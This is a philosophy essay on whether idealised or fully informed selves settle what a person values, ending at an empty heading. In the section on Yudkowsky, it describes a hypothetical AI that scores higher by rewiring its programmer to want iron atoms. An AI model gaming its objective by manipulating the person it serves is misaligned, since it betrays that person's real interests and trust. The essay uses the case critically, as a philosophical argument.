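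Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, could probably save more than one life with the money. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. He has no false beliefs, so anyone who says he should donate has to explain why his vivid moments count for more than his ordinary ones. Vividness doesn't always seem to improve decisions, since a patient who pictures every cut may refuse an operation she needs.

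Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't. Learning more might not change either desire. A critic who calls the sadistic desire a mistake is siding with her wish to be rid of it, as most people side with a heroin addict's wish to stop wanting heroin.

Cindy is an average utilitarian, so she thinks the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Carlsmith supposes that she would switch to maximising total well-being if she knew more about what her view implies. For example, suppose a world contains ten people in torment, each with a well-being of −100. Adding ten more people at −90 raises the average to −95, so Cindy's principle favours it, although the total falls from −1,000 to −1,900. She learns something about her principle by working this out, but nothing about the world, and she could accept the result. The total view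 also has awkward implications. It ranks 1,000 people with a well-being of 1 above ten people with a well-being of 90, and if Cindy had thought about that case first, she might have remained an average utilitarian.

Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether people find this kind of standard attractive because they mistake it for the removal of errors like Alfred's.

### From Sidgwick to Smith

John Stuart Mill thought that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* was first published in 1874, extended this idea to anything a person might want. He considered the suggestion that something is desirable for a person if they would desire it given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

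Later philosophers made different choices about whom to idealize and how. Roderick Firth (1952) tried to explain right and wrong in terms of how an ideal observer would react. Richard Brandt (1979) imagined a person going over the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton (1986), David Lewis (1989) and Michael Smith (1994) later gave their own accounts.

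| | Who is idealised | In what respects | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person whose good is in question | Foresees and fully imagines the results of each option | What she would desire for herself |
| Firth | A hypothetical observer, who need not be anyone's better self | Knows every non-moral fact and imagines it vividly; has no stake in the matter and no favourites; is consistent and otherwise normal | The observer's approval or disapproval |
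| Brandt | The person | Has vividly rehearsed the relevant facts that science and public evidence can supply | Her own desires, as they are afterwards |
| Railton | The person | Knows herself and her situation fully and vividly; makes no errors about means | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | The speaker and people like her | Imagine the thing as fully as possible | What they would want to want |
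| Smith | The person | Has no false beliefs and all relevant true ones; has reasoned her desires into a coherent whole | What she would want her actual self to do |

Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts when the improvement consists mainly in knowing and vividly grasping the facts.

Railton and Smith ask what the ideal self would want for the actual person, rather than for itself. Smith explains why with an example from the philosopher Gary Watson. A man who has just lost at squash is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. His ideal self, who is calm, would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual man walked over, he would probably hit his opponent, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, someone who already knows everything has no wish to learn French, but might well want their ignorant actual self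 to learn it.

Firth's observer could in principle set one standard for everybody. The other accounts start from particular people, so they may give different people different answers. Smith expected everyone's fully rational self to want the same things in the same circumstances, but Lewis allowed that people might differ.

### What "and because" adds

Carlsmith defines idealising subjectivism as the view that something is valuable in itself, relative to a person, if and only if, *and because*, that person would have a certain attitude towards it after going through an idealising procedure. The attitude might be desire, commitment or endorsement. Being valuable in this sense means giving the person a reason to act that doesn't depend on some further end.

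A moral realist could accept everything in this definition except the words "and because". If pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks, a fully informed person would presumably know this and want pleasure. Pleasure would then be good if and only if a fully informed person wanted it, much as the temperature is 30 degrees if and only if a perfect thermometer reads 30. But the thermometer reads 30 because the temperature is 30 degrees, and the realist thinks a fully informed person would want pleasure because it is good. An idealising subjectivist thinks the reverse, that pleasure is good for someone because their ideal self would want it. This would still be subjectivism if every ideal self wanted the same things, as long as those things were good because the ideal selves wanted them.

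The direction of explanation matters for the argument that every standard is human. On the content reading of that argument, attitudes determine what the standard requires, and this is correct if idealising subjectivism is true.

### Repairing a watch

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) uses a comparison with a watch to raise a problem for everyone who idealises the valuer. Changing a watch's battery to tell the time more reliably makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery would be no reason to repair it. Improving the valuer looks like improving the watch, so it seems to presuppose values that exist independently of the valuer, which subjectivists deny.

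Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends full-information accounts of well-being against Enoch's argument. In Sobel's summary, Enoch considers four reasons for idealising, beginning with the watch owner's. A subjectivist can't use that reason, because subjectivism holds that there is no independent truth about value for an ideal self to track.

Subjectivists could appeal instead to the verdicts their theory gives. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. Informed desires give a more believable answer here than actual ones. Enoch grants this but replies that a great many theories could match the verdicts people already accept, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Sobel finds it strange to suggest that philosophers chose full information to get the answers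 they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a poor choice for anyone trying to reach a particular answer.

Lewis appealed to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires they form as a result. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining things clearly helps them detect values that are already there. On his view, the practice is realist, so a subjectivist cannot use it as support.

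A subjectivist can still propose revising ordinary practice. They can admit that people talk about value as if it were independent of them, call this a mistake, and offer a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument does not undermine this kind of account. This is a significant concession because, as Sobel says, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their views as revisions of this kind.

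Colour may also be a better comparison than the watch. Even if tomatoes are red only because of how they look to people, we can judge their colour by how they look in daylight rather than under a green lamp. But people broadly agree about the right light for judging colours, and they agree less about the right conditions for deciding what to want.

### What an option is really like

Sobel's own reason for idealising, which he thinks has always been obvious, is that information shows people what an option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can do this double-blind, with no view about which flavour ought to win. The only independent fact they are trying to get right is what each flavour is like for her, and that isn't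 a fact about value.

He adds that a desire that depends on ignorance is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she still wanted to marry him after learning what the marriage would be like, she would want the actual marriage. Subjectivists care about what people want, so their own view gives them a reason to prefer informed desires.

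Enoch also argues that subjectivists should rely on actual desires by default, because what is good for a person must engage that person as they are now. Sobel answers that informed desires don't usually feel alien. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for them to avoid asking because the answer might give them new desires.

The ice cream example may prove less than Sobel wants. Perhaps the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour from the start and used the test only to find out which one that was, in which case she resembles Alfred. Donald Hubin's view fits this reading, because he gives authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses information only to find the means to satisfy them. On his account, disappointment on getting something is a sign that the person never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch rejects this solution because he thinks Hubin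 must also justify counting some desires and ignoring others.

Sobel's reply shows that an improvement can make sense without independent values. It is most convincing when someone is ignorant about an option, as in the marriage case, and it may help with Denny, who arguably hasn't grasped what saving a life is like. It gives no reason to favor Harriet's wish to be kinder over her wish to see a co-worker suffer, since she could picture the suffering accurately and still want it. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and stood by his objection.

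Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, also thinks Sobel's reply is too narrow, since at best it justifies one aspect of an account of what is good for a person. He suggests a broader reason, drawn from Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions get results they dislike, such as ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage or a community in which nobody trusts anybody. They learn to correct their reactions to avoid these problems, without assuming that the corrected reactions track an independent truth.

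On this account, the best correction depends on the problem. People need the viewpoint of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator to avoid conflict with others. They need an experienced, unprejudiced critic for pleasures of taste, and an adviser who knows their situation for their own long-term interests. These viewpoints can lead to different judgments. For example, an inventive pop star who mistreats her assistants may deserve the critic's admiration but not the spectator's. This account seems to explain more naturally why people value calm and empathy as well as information. But it relies on people already wanting to avoid certain outcomes, so someone who didn't mind conflict would have less reason to adopt the spectator's view. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealising overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory.

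### Comparing every possible life

A perfect forecast may also be impossible. In a 1994 article, Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. To know which of many possible first kisses would be best, the ideal self would have to know what each was like. But after trying one, it could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anyone.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that whole lives raise a similar problem. What people can appreciate depends on their character, and the traits that let someone feel the full appeal of life in a silent monastery may prevent them from fully appreciating life on a crowded trading floor. If so, no one could fully appreciate both lives from the inside or judge fairly between them.

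Wiping the ideal self's memory between trials might help, because each kiss would stay fresh. But someone has to compare the kisses at the end, which requires remembering them, and a judge who remembers them all looks back on each with a more experienced eye. The ideal self could instead learn about the lives from reports, but then it would lack the vivid acquaintance that idealising was meant to provide.

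The objection is strongest against a complete ranking of every possible life. People often make smaller comparisons quite well, such as between their current job and one they left last year. Sobel accepts that full-information accounts would face a serious problem if it were impossible to forecast all the options, but still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

### Galaxy Joe

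Carlsmith thinks being fully informed would take something closer to a god, though many writers treat full information as if an ordinary person could have it after a few minor changes. His example is "galaxy Joe", an imagined version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe an ideal world, in which light bounces around tiny mirror-like machines in enormously complex patterns. The machines are computing something that Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but when Joe asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Joe feels drawn to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

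Under idealising subjectivism, whether galaxy Joe is correct depends on whether the right procedure produced him. If it did, the machines are more valuable than the puppies relative to the ordinary Joe; if not, galaxy Joe's values have no special authority for the ordinary Joe, however clever he is. Both Joes know that the ordinary one would agree if he went through the same process, but this doesn't show that the process is the right one, because he would also come to value eating bricks if someone rewired his brain to make him do so.

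People would avoid this difficulty if they were built like Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction "maximize paperclips" written in one particular part of its design. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check that the instruction was still there. But they could also read its values directly, so they wouldn't need to ask what an ideal Clippy would want. Human beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine how to separate them. Idealising is supposed to turn this tangle into definite values. So nobody can choose an idealising procedure by requiring it to leave the person's values unchanged, because on this view the procedure determines what those values are.

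### Insight or manipulation

People ordinarily distinguish learning from brainwashing. For matters of fact, they can often do this by checking whether the new belief is true. A fiery speaker who convinces someone that two plus two is five has misled them. Idealising subjectivists have no such check for terminal values.

One possible test for manipulation is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could make people believe anything looks more like mind control than persuasion. But people who love their home towns would have loved other towns just as much if they had grown up there, and few regard that as manipulation. The usual objection to such influences is that they don't depend on the truth, but there is no independent truth about which town to love.

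The test also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too thinks it would corrupt her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Machines that produce intense bliss raise the same question. Their users come to regard time in the machine as the highest good. They may have discovered how good it is, or become addicts who are happy about it.

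We need a way to pick out the real improvements in these cases, and Carlsmith considers three. Someone could choose the idealisation procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, according to their actual attitudes, or according to the attitudes they would have if idealised.

### Ignoring the person's attitudes

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and it prevents mistakes like Alfred's. Carlsmith also sees some merit in the idea that a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world, and so has no reason to put off a decision.

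Some people care little about the truth and would deliberately shut off inquiry if they could, and it isn't obvious why their values should depend on what they would want if they knew everything. The ideal self may also be too different from the actual person to have authority over that person's values. With enough additions, a dog could become a galaxy-sized mind too, but hardly anyone deciding whether to put the dog down would think that mind had much authority over what the dog truly values. Anyone who thinks humans are different needs to explain why.

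The order in which you learn things is also a problem. Ten influential books can be read in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders. Two versions of the same person could read all ten and have the same information but different values, because the book each read first shaped how they interpreted the rest. Cindy's cases could work like this, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects in professional philosophers after only a few examples.

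Information also doesn't settle conflicts between values. Reflective equilibrium, for example, requires balancing simple principles against intuitions about cases. If a theory gets one point for each intuition it fits and loses *w* points for each principle it uses, then a theory with one principle that fits seven intuitions scores 7 − *w*, and one with five principles that fits ten scores 10 − 5*w*. The simpler theory wins only when *w* is greater than 0.75, and someone could know every fact about the world without learning what *w* should be.

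Carlsmith questions whether ethics should give simplicity as much weight as science does. Simplicity may help scientists because the truth they seek is often simple, but idealising subjectivists aren't looking for an independent truth. He has the same doubt about proposals to let many copies of a person argue, trade and vote. Someone has to choose the voting rules, and nobody has shown that one set is best whatever the person cares about. Applying such a process to a whole population would also require a choice about how to combine different people's values.

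### Asking the actual person

The most natural way to choose *w*, or the voting rules, is to ask the person. If she trusts empathy and calm reflection, her ideal self should have them. This fits subjectivism, but a person can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to want. Telling her to use whichever method she thinks best doesn't resolve that conflict, just as telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote using the best one doesn't settle which system to use.

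A person might have an implicit method that she has never put into words. Carlsmith accepts that she would do something definite in every fully described situation, but doubts that this amounts to a plan. For example, a man named Bob might set up a different kind of parliament of copies of himself depending on the weather or his breakfast. Asking Bob which situation best represents his real plan may not help, because his answer may also depend on his breakfast.

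Harriet's case raises a different problem. Her wish not to be cruel is a desire about a desire, but that alone doesn't explain why it should take priority over her cruel impulse. If she had a kind impulse and wished she were more ruthless, a rule that always favored the desire about a desire would remove the kindness.

People also change their minds about methods when they see where the methods lead. Someone who learns that her favourite way of reflecting would make her give up a value she cherishes may reasonably decide that the method is flawed. But if her present view of the method is final, she can't have been wrong to favour it. Others might choose to fix their beliefs early and stay deceived for good. Most people want to say that these others would choose differently if they were better informed, but that already appeals to an idealised self.

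### Asking the ideal person

Using a person's idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure is circular, because we already need a procedure to know which ideal self to ask. A possible way out is to require that anyone who goes through a procedure endorses having done so, but far too many procedures meet that requirement.

| What happens to the altruist | Her resulting values | Her view of what happened |
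|---|---|---|
| She reads the novel | Egoism | It opened her eyes |
| She never reads the novel | Altruism | She was right to avoid it |
| Someone brainwashes her to value paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | She finally saw what matters |

One commenter on Carlsmith's argument suggested that people improve themselves in small steps. They could remove an obvious problem, such as a constant emergency, and let the resulting selves choose the next improvement. Each self would have to approve a step before taking it, so the altruist could refuse to be brainwashed. This is sensible advice, but the commenter thought it would become much less useful once people had fixed the most urgent problems, and hard questions would remain about which kinds of improvement are best. Even an early step can change the balance between someone's conflicting desires.

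Adding supervision doesn't provide a natural stopping point. Ten copies of Joe might think for a thousand years and accept a step of reasoning only if ten more copies, who have also thought about it for a thousand years, approve it. But a hundred copies might catch an error that ten would miss, and a billion years might be better than a thousand. In practice, limited time and money would end the process, but a definition of value needs a reason to stop at one point rather than another, and Carlsmith can't find one.

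### Partial agreement and choice

These choices may matter less than they seem to. They wouldn't matter at all if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Carlsmith hopes for some convergence but knows of no guarantee. Agreement on some points is more likely. He doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagreed about galaxy Joe's machines. If almost all of them reject something, he can call it a mistake for him without choosing among them, just as we can call some people bald without being able to say exactly how few hairs it takes.

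To call one of Anna's present values flawed, a critic may need to know only that nearly every credible way of informing her would lead her to refuse supermarket meat, not what her ideal values are in full. That is a large claim about psychology, and the class on meat ethics is only slight evidence for it. Even if the claim is true of Anna, it could be false of someone else, since a perfectly informed and consistent agent could still want others to suffer.

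Different procedures for working out what a person would value if they knew more might converge on the same answer. One commenter pointed out that betting on this convergence only suits people whose values are still vague. They gain by deferring to the procedures if the procedures agree, and lose nothing if they don't. But if the procedures disagree, someone with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of one of them.

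Carlsmith concludes that an ideal self cannot provide the single authoritative standard that many subjectivists hope for. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how far to defer to various hypothetical versions of themselves. He illustrates the need for choice with a simple version of the theory, on which people should do whatever they would do with full information. A man who has just acquired full information asks what to do. On this theory, he should do whatever he would do in exactly this situation, but that is what he is trying to decide, so at some point he has to choose without consulting a further self.

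According to Carlsmith, this is closer to existentialism than to moral realism, and such choices arise throughout the process, not only after the facts are known. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because what he would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith therefore treats imagined selves as advisers. He trusts a self that can travel anywhere in time and see other people's lives clearly, but he trusts it less as it becomes harder to understand.

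Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary. He calls it infallible in a sense, because there is nothing for it to get wrong. One commenter thought "infallible" was the wrong word, and that at some level "correct" stops making sense, as it does for a taste in food. Another doubted that anyone is detached enough from their possible selves to choose freely among them, since the chooser is also a product of upbringing and luck. This second comment seems right, and it limits what Carlsmith's friend can do by rejecting Voldemort. The friend would be relying on his current values, which a critic could also call flawed.

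## Consistent but monstrous values: Caligula and the Knobheads

Carlsmith's friend can reject a Voldemort-like ideal self because he already cares about other things, but Voldemort himself has no other values that would give him a reason to reject it. If someone is cruel, consistent and fully informed, a critic can't point to a conflict among his values, a fact he has missed, or a better-informed self who would disagree with him. Philosophers have invented several characters like this to test whether their values are flawed by some other standard.

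### Three cases with no mistake to correct

The real Caligula, who ruled Rome from AD 37 to 41, was notorious for his cruelty. He presumably had other aims that cruelty could frustrate, such as staying alive, and officers of his own guard murdered him. In *Morality as consistency in living*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows every relevant fact and reasons faultlessly, and his cruelty can't frustrate his other aims because he has none. Picturing his victims' pain more vividly would only make him better at causing it.

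Derek Parfit (1995) described a man who harms only himself. The man cares equally about his whole future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. In Parfit's original version, he minds the pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes.

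Schwitzgebel's Knobheads are a whole species with a monstrous value, intelligent beings much like us who live on a distant planet. From the age of five, most Knobhead children grow a bony knob on the forehead. The knob does nothing, but adults are very proud of theirs and have built their society around them. The Knobheads kill the roughly 5% of children who never start to grow one, though these children are otherwise normal. Some Knobhead philosophers know of ethical principles that condemn the killing, but the Knobheads are so sure it is required that they adjust the principles instead. They say that a knob is essential to a Knobhead's life, that sparing the children would disrupt society, and that these children would use up resources that proper children need.

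The Knobheads could test some of these claims by letting a few knobless children grow up. To make the case as hard as the other two, suppose they did this, found the disruption was slight, and still believe they must kill.

Philosophers have given four main answers to whether such values are flawed:

| Answer | Are the values flawed? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Parfit) | Yes | What is worth wanting, whatever anyone wants |
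| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | Yes | What every agent accepts by valuing anything at all |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | Not by the agent's own standard | What follows from the things this agent already values |
| Fixed question (Yudkowsky) | Yes | The question humans ask when they ask what is right |

### Parfit: desires that are irrational in themselves

Parfit says the Tuesday man's preference is open to criticism even though he has no false beliefs. The agony will be much worse than the mild pain, which is a reason not to prefer it, and its coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

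Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, contrasts this view with the Deliberative Theory, which closely resembles a full-information account. According to that theory, people have most reason to do what would best achieve the things they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If someone who owned a Doomsday Machine still had this preference after ideal deliberation, the Deliberative Theory implies that using the machine would be rational.

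A defender of the theory could say that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender must already have used a standard other than deliberation to decide which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction about how people would deliberate, it is hard to know whether it is correct. Even if it is, a complete theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with such a preference if anyone had it.

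In Parfit's own view, a desire is irrational if its object has no feature that makes it worth wanting. People ordinarily seem to want things because of such features. Someone's reason for helping a stranger is usually that he needs help, not that she wants to help him, and her reason for reading a book may be that it is witty. Parfit imagines someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future, though he won't enjoy it or feel less guilty because of it. Most people would call this desire irrational, and if they are right, a desire can be flawed without resting on a factual mistake.

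Even if the Tuesday man is irrational, it takes a further argument to show that Caligula is too. In 1984 Parfit left open whether reason requires people to care about others' needs. A realist can argue that agony is bad because of how it feels, so whose agony it is matters no more than which day it falls on. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Parfit's case against discounting distant pain rests partly on the pain being one's own. He says that delay makes the pain neither less painful nor "any less ours", and the pain of Caligula's victims was never going to be Caligula's. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about Tuesdays and still doubt that Caligula is irrational.

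In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that realism about value follows from his general views about reality and knowledge with little extra argument. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts this, but replies that realists have also wanted what Gibbard calls "conclusive to-be-doneness". Suppose it is a fact that Caligula's aim is bad, just as it is a fact that his palace is large. He could admit this and go on torturing people without making a mistake about anything. Parfit makes the stronger claim that the victims' agony gives Caligula a reason to stop, whatever he cares about. That claim could be true even if it never moved him. But the realist still has to explain how anyone could know it, and intuitions about Parfit's example of a man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays are only modest evidence.

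### Korsgaard: what valuing anything commits you to

Kantian constructivists try to reach the realist's verdict without independent moral facts. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from a person's ability to step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, the person needs a reason, and Korsgaard thinks reasons come from a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself, such as being a mother or a doctor.

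Someone can give up being a doctor and lose the reasons that came with that identity. But if she gave up every practical identity, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she reflects on her impulses, and Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. Korsgaard therefore argues that if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity as their source.

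Korsgaard then extends the argument to other people. She says that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. Suppose a stranger asks his tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" According to Korsgaard, the tormentor can't hear this as mere noise and has to recognise that the stranger has given him a reason to stop.

If she is right, Caligula is inconsistent after all, because in treating his own aims as worth pursuing he values the capacity to set aims, which his victims also have. If her argument worked, it would be the most useful of the four answers, because it would apply to any agent, whatever that agent cared about at first.

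But both main steps are open to doubt. A miser may value gold only because he grew up poor, yet he needn't value his poor childhood. Caligula's aims could likewise depend on his reflective nature without giving him any reason to value that nature. He could also understand a victim's plea perfectly without sharing the victim's reason. Two bidders at an auction each understand why the other wants the painting, but that gives neither of them a reason to let the other win.

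The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso whose code of strength and honour makes him feel bound to do hideous things. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but that if he reflected far enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give up his role. Her reply is plausible for most actual gangsters, who love their children and resent being treated unjustly. It doesn't work for someone who, by stipulation, has finished reflecting and found nothing to give up.

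Enoch argues that even if valuing humanity were part of being an agent, Caligula could ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", something much like an agent but without that commitment. A Kantian can answer that nobody can opt out of agency, since even asking the question is an exercise of it. Enoch replies that being unable to opt out doesn't give anyone a reason to care about the aims of agency, just as someone who can't leave a game of chess may still have no reason to try to checkmate his opponent.

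### Street: imagining such agents in more detail

Sharon Street argues against realism on the grounds that evolution shaped human values. She agrees with Korsgaard that truths about reasons depend on what follows from an agent's own standpoint, but she doesn't think every standpoint leads to morality. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula could have most reason to torture people. She thinks this seems absurd largely because we don't imagine such agents in enough detail.

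*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on a philosophy blog, explains how she applies this to the Tuesday man. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that he minds the pain once Tuesday begins. Then on Monday he might chain himself to the torturer's chair to stop his Tuesday self from escaping, and on Tuesday he would try to break the chain. He is almost two agents in conflict. It is bad that one makes the other suffer, but that isn't clearly a failure of reason in either.

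Or suppose he remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. Street's character Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle in which he becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He doesn't suffer from the pain in the ordinary way, so his choice seems much less strange.

The blog post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference may therefore track how the pain affects him, and not the day. To separate the two, the post offers him a choice between these options:

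- Intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday and prevents any detachment.
- Moderate suffering from the same machine on Wednesday.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable, because he knows he will suffer just as anyone else would.

This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, because it shows that she made the Tuesday man look reasonable by changing how much he suffers. But it doesn't show that a man who chose Tuesday would be making an error by his own standard. The objection relies on the intuition that his choice is irrational, and Street can answer that our intuitions are those of creatures who have never had such a preference.

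Caligula needs separate treatment because his victims really do suffer. A commenter on exapologist's post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports that Street distinguishes moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. Caligula could then be wicked and have a moral reason to stop, without having most reason to stop. The commenter finds it hard to believe that Caligula would count as good if everyone's attitudes changed. He suggests that a constructivist could treat moral facts as independent of everyone's attitudes but deny that they automatically give everyone a reason to act. On this view, both "Caligula is evil" and "Caligula has no reason to be otherwise" are true.

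This may be less alarming than it sounds, because on Street's view, other people who value their lives and one another still have every reason to lock Caligula up. But they can't claim that he would agree if he thought more clearly. The view also implies that someone who walks past a drowning child he could save without risk or sacrifice has no reason to save her if none of his values support doing so.

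exapologist prefers a version tied to species. Evolution gave human beings certain basic evaluative judgements, and every member of the species has reasons that follow from them. If someone asks why those judgements and not others, the answer is "that's just how we're made". This version can criticise a human Caligula for lacking what human beings normally care about. But it gives the wrong result for the Knobheads, because their prejudice is normal for their species, and the few who reject it would be the defective ones.

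### Yudkowsky's two calculators

The remaining answer is to hold fixed a standard that humans already use. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces this idea with a badly designed AI told to do what its programmer wants. The AI gets 20 points for 20 units of something the programmer wants weakly, and 60 points for 30 units of something he wants strongly. If the first thing is hard to obtain, the AI scores higher by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. He then gets exactly what he wants, but hardly anyone would call this a good outcome, so people evidently don't judge a future only by whether those living in it have what they want.

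Yudkowsky compares the mistake to one about calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3" on an ordinary calculator, it tries to work out what 2 + 3 is, and if it shows 6, it is wrong. A second calculator tries to work out what it will itself display. Whatever it displays is automatically correct, so it can never make an error. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the ordinary calculator. His argument about the word "right" goes roughly as follows:

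1. When people ask what is right, they are asking about something in particular. His examples include how to save people from harm, how to have more fun and how to gain more control over our lives, and he says the list contains around a thousand other things.
2. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone decides, just as the sum of 2 and 3 doesn't depend on what a calculator displays.
3. Nobody can state the whole question, because it is built into human brains, which can't read their own workings. People can therefore be wrong about the answer. Moral arguments can change their values, and even what they count as a moral argument, but all of these changes grow out of one starting point.
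4. To call a value flawed is to say that it does badly by this question. On that test, the values of Caligula and the Knobheads are flawed.

This differs from idealising subjectivism. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that Yudkowsky's "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary. What a better-informed self would do may be evidence about the answer, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

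### Relativism answered or renamed?

Yudkowsky's "right" works much like what the philosopher Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" isn't, because it would have referred to Franklin's neighbour if the neighbour had invented them. "Water" is rigid too. It refers to H₂O, so if rivers had contained some other clear liquid, they would not have contained water, even if people had called it "water".

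Suppose that a drug makes every human approve of killing knobless children. The meaning of "right" determines whether this changes anything:

| What "right" means | Killing knobless children before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever humans approve of at the time | Wrong | Right |
| The answer to the fixed human question | Wrong | Wrong |
| The answer to the Knobheads' fixed question | Right | Right |

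On the simplest kind of relativism, a society can make anything right by coming to approve of it. Yudkowsky avoids this by fixing the question, as the top two rows show. People who took the drug would say that the killing was right, but they would be answering a different question from ours.

The bottom two rows show the drawback, which is that the Knobheads can make the same argument about their own word, and each step is as sound for them as it is for us. Yudkowsky accepts this symmetry. He imagines the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. They think it important to split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and see no point in music. He says they do what is "p-right" and humans do what is right, and both sides could agree on this. He adds that humans really are better than the Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives.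 The Pebblesorters are p-better, but he sees no reason to care about that.

Many people will feel that this leaves something out. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested that feeling by imagining a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to guide their actions and criticise one another, but whose words track a different property. If their word for water referred to a different liquid, visiting chemists would see that the two planets were talking about different things. But most people think that visitors and inhabitants who argued about what is "right" would still be disagreeing. If a human and a Knobhead stand over a five-year-old and one says "Killing her is wrong" while the other says "Killing her is right", it seems odd to call this a misunderstanding about words.

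Yudkowsky could reply that the two do have a conflict, but over what happens to the child rather than over a fact. That seems accurate, but it means nothing would show that the human had asked the better question, except in the human sense of "better". Most opponents of relativism wanted to deny this. Holding the question fixed answers the worry that approval makes things right, but each side can still condemn the other only by its own standard. On that point, the view differs from relativism mostly in name.

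It also complicates the content reading of the argument that every standard is human. On that reading, a different ranking would have been correct if people had cared about different things. Yudkowsky can deny this, because "correct" refers to the ranking that actual humans use. But if people had cared about different things, they would have used the word for a different ranking and found no fault with that ranking. So human attitudes still determine which standard "correct" refers to, even though that standard stays the same when we imagine people with different attitudes.

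Choosing the fixed question is harder than the calculator example suggests. In the discussion of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, another essay on this view, one commenter takes the question to be the computation your brain performs when you try to work out what you should do. But a calculator that shows 6 for 2 + 3 could be a broken adding machine or a working machine that computes something else, and its behaviour alone doesn't settle which, as Armstrong and Mindermann found with values and biases. If Caligula is human, his brain may perform a different computation from everyone else's, so someone has to decide whether he is getting the human question wrong or correctly answering a different one.

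### Judging from a human point of view

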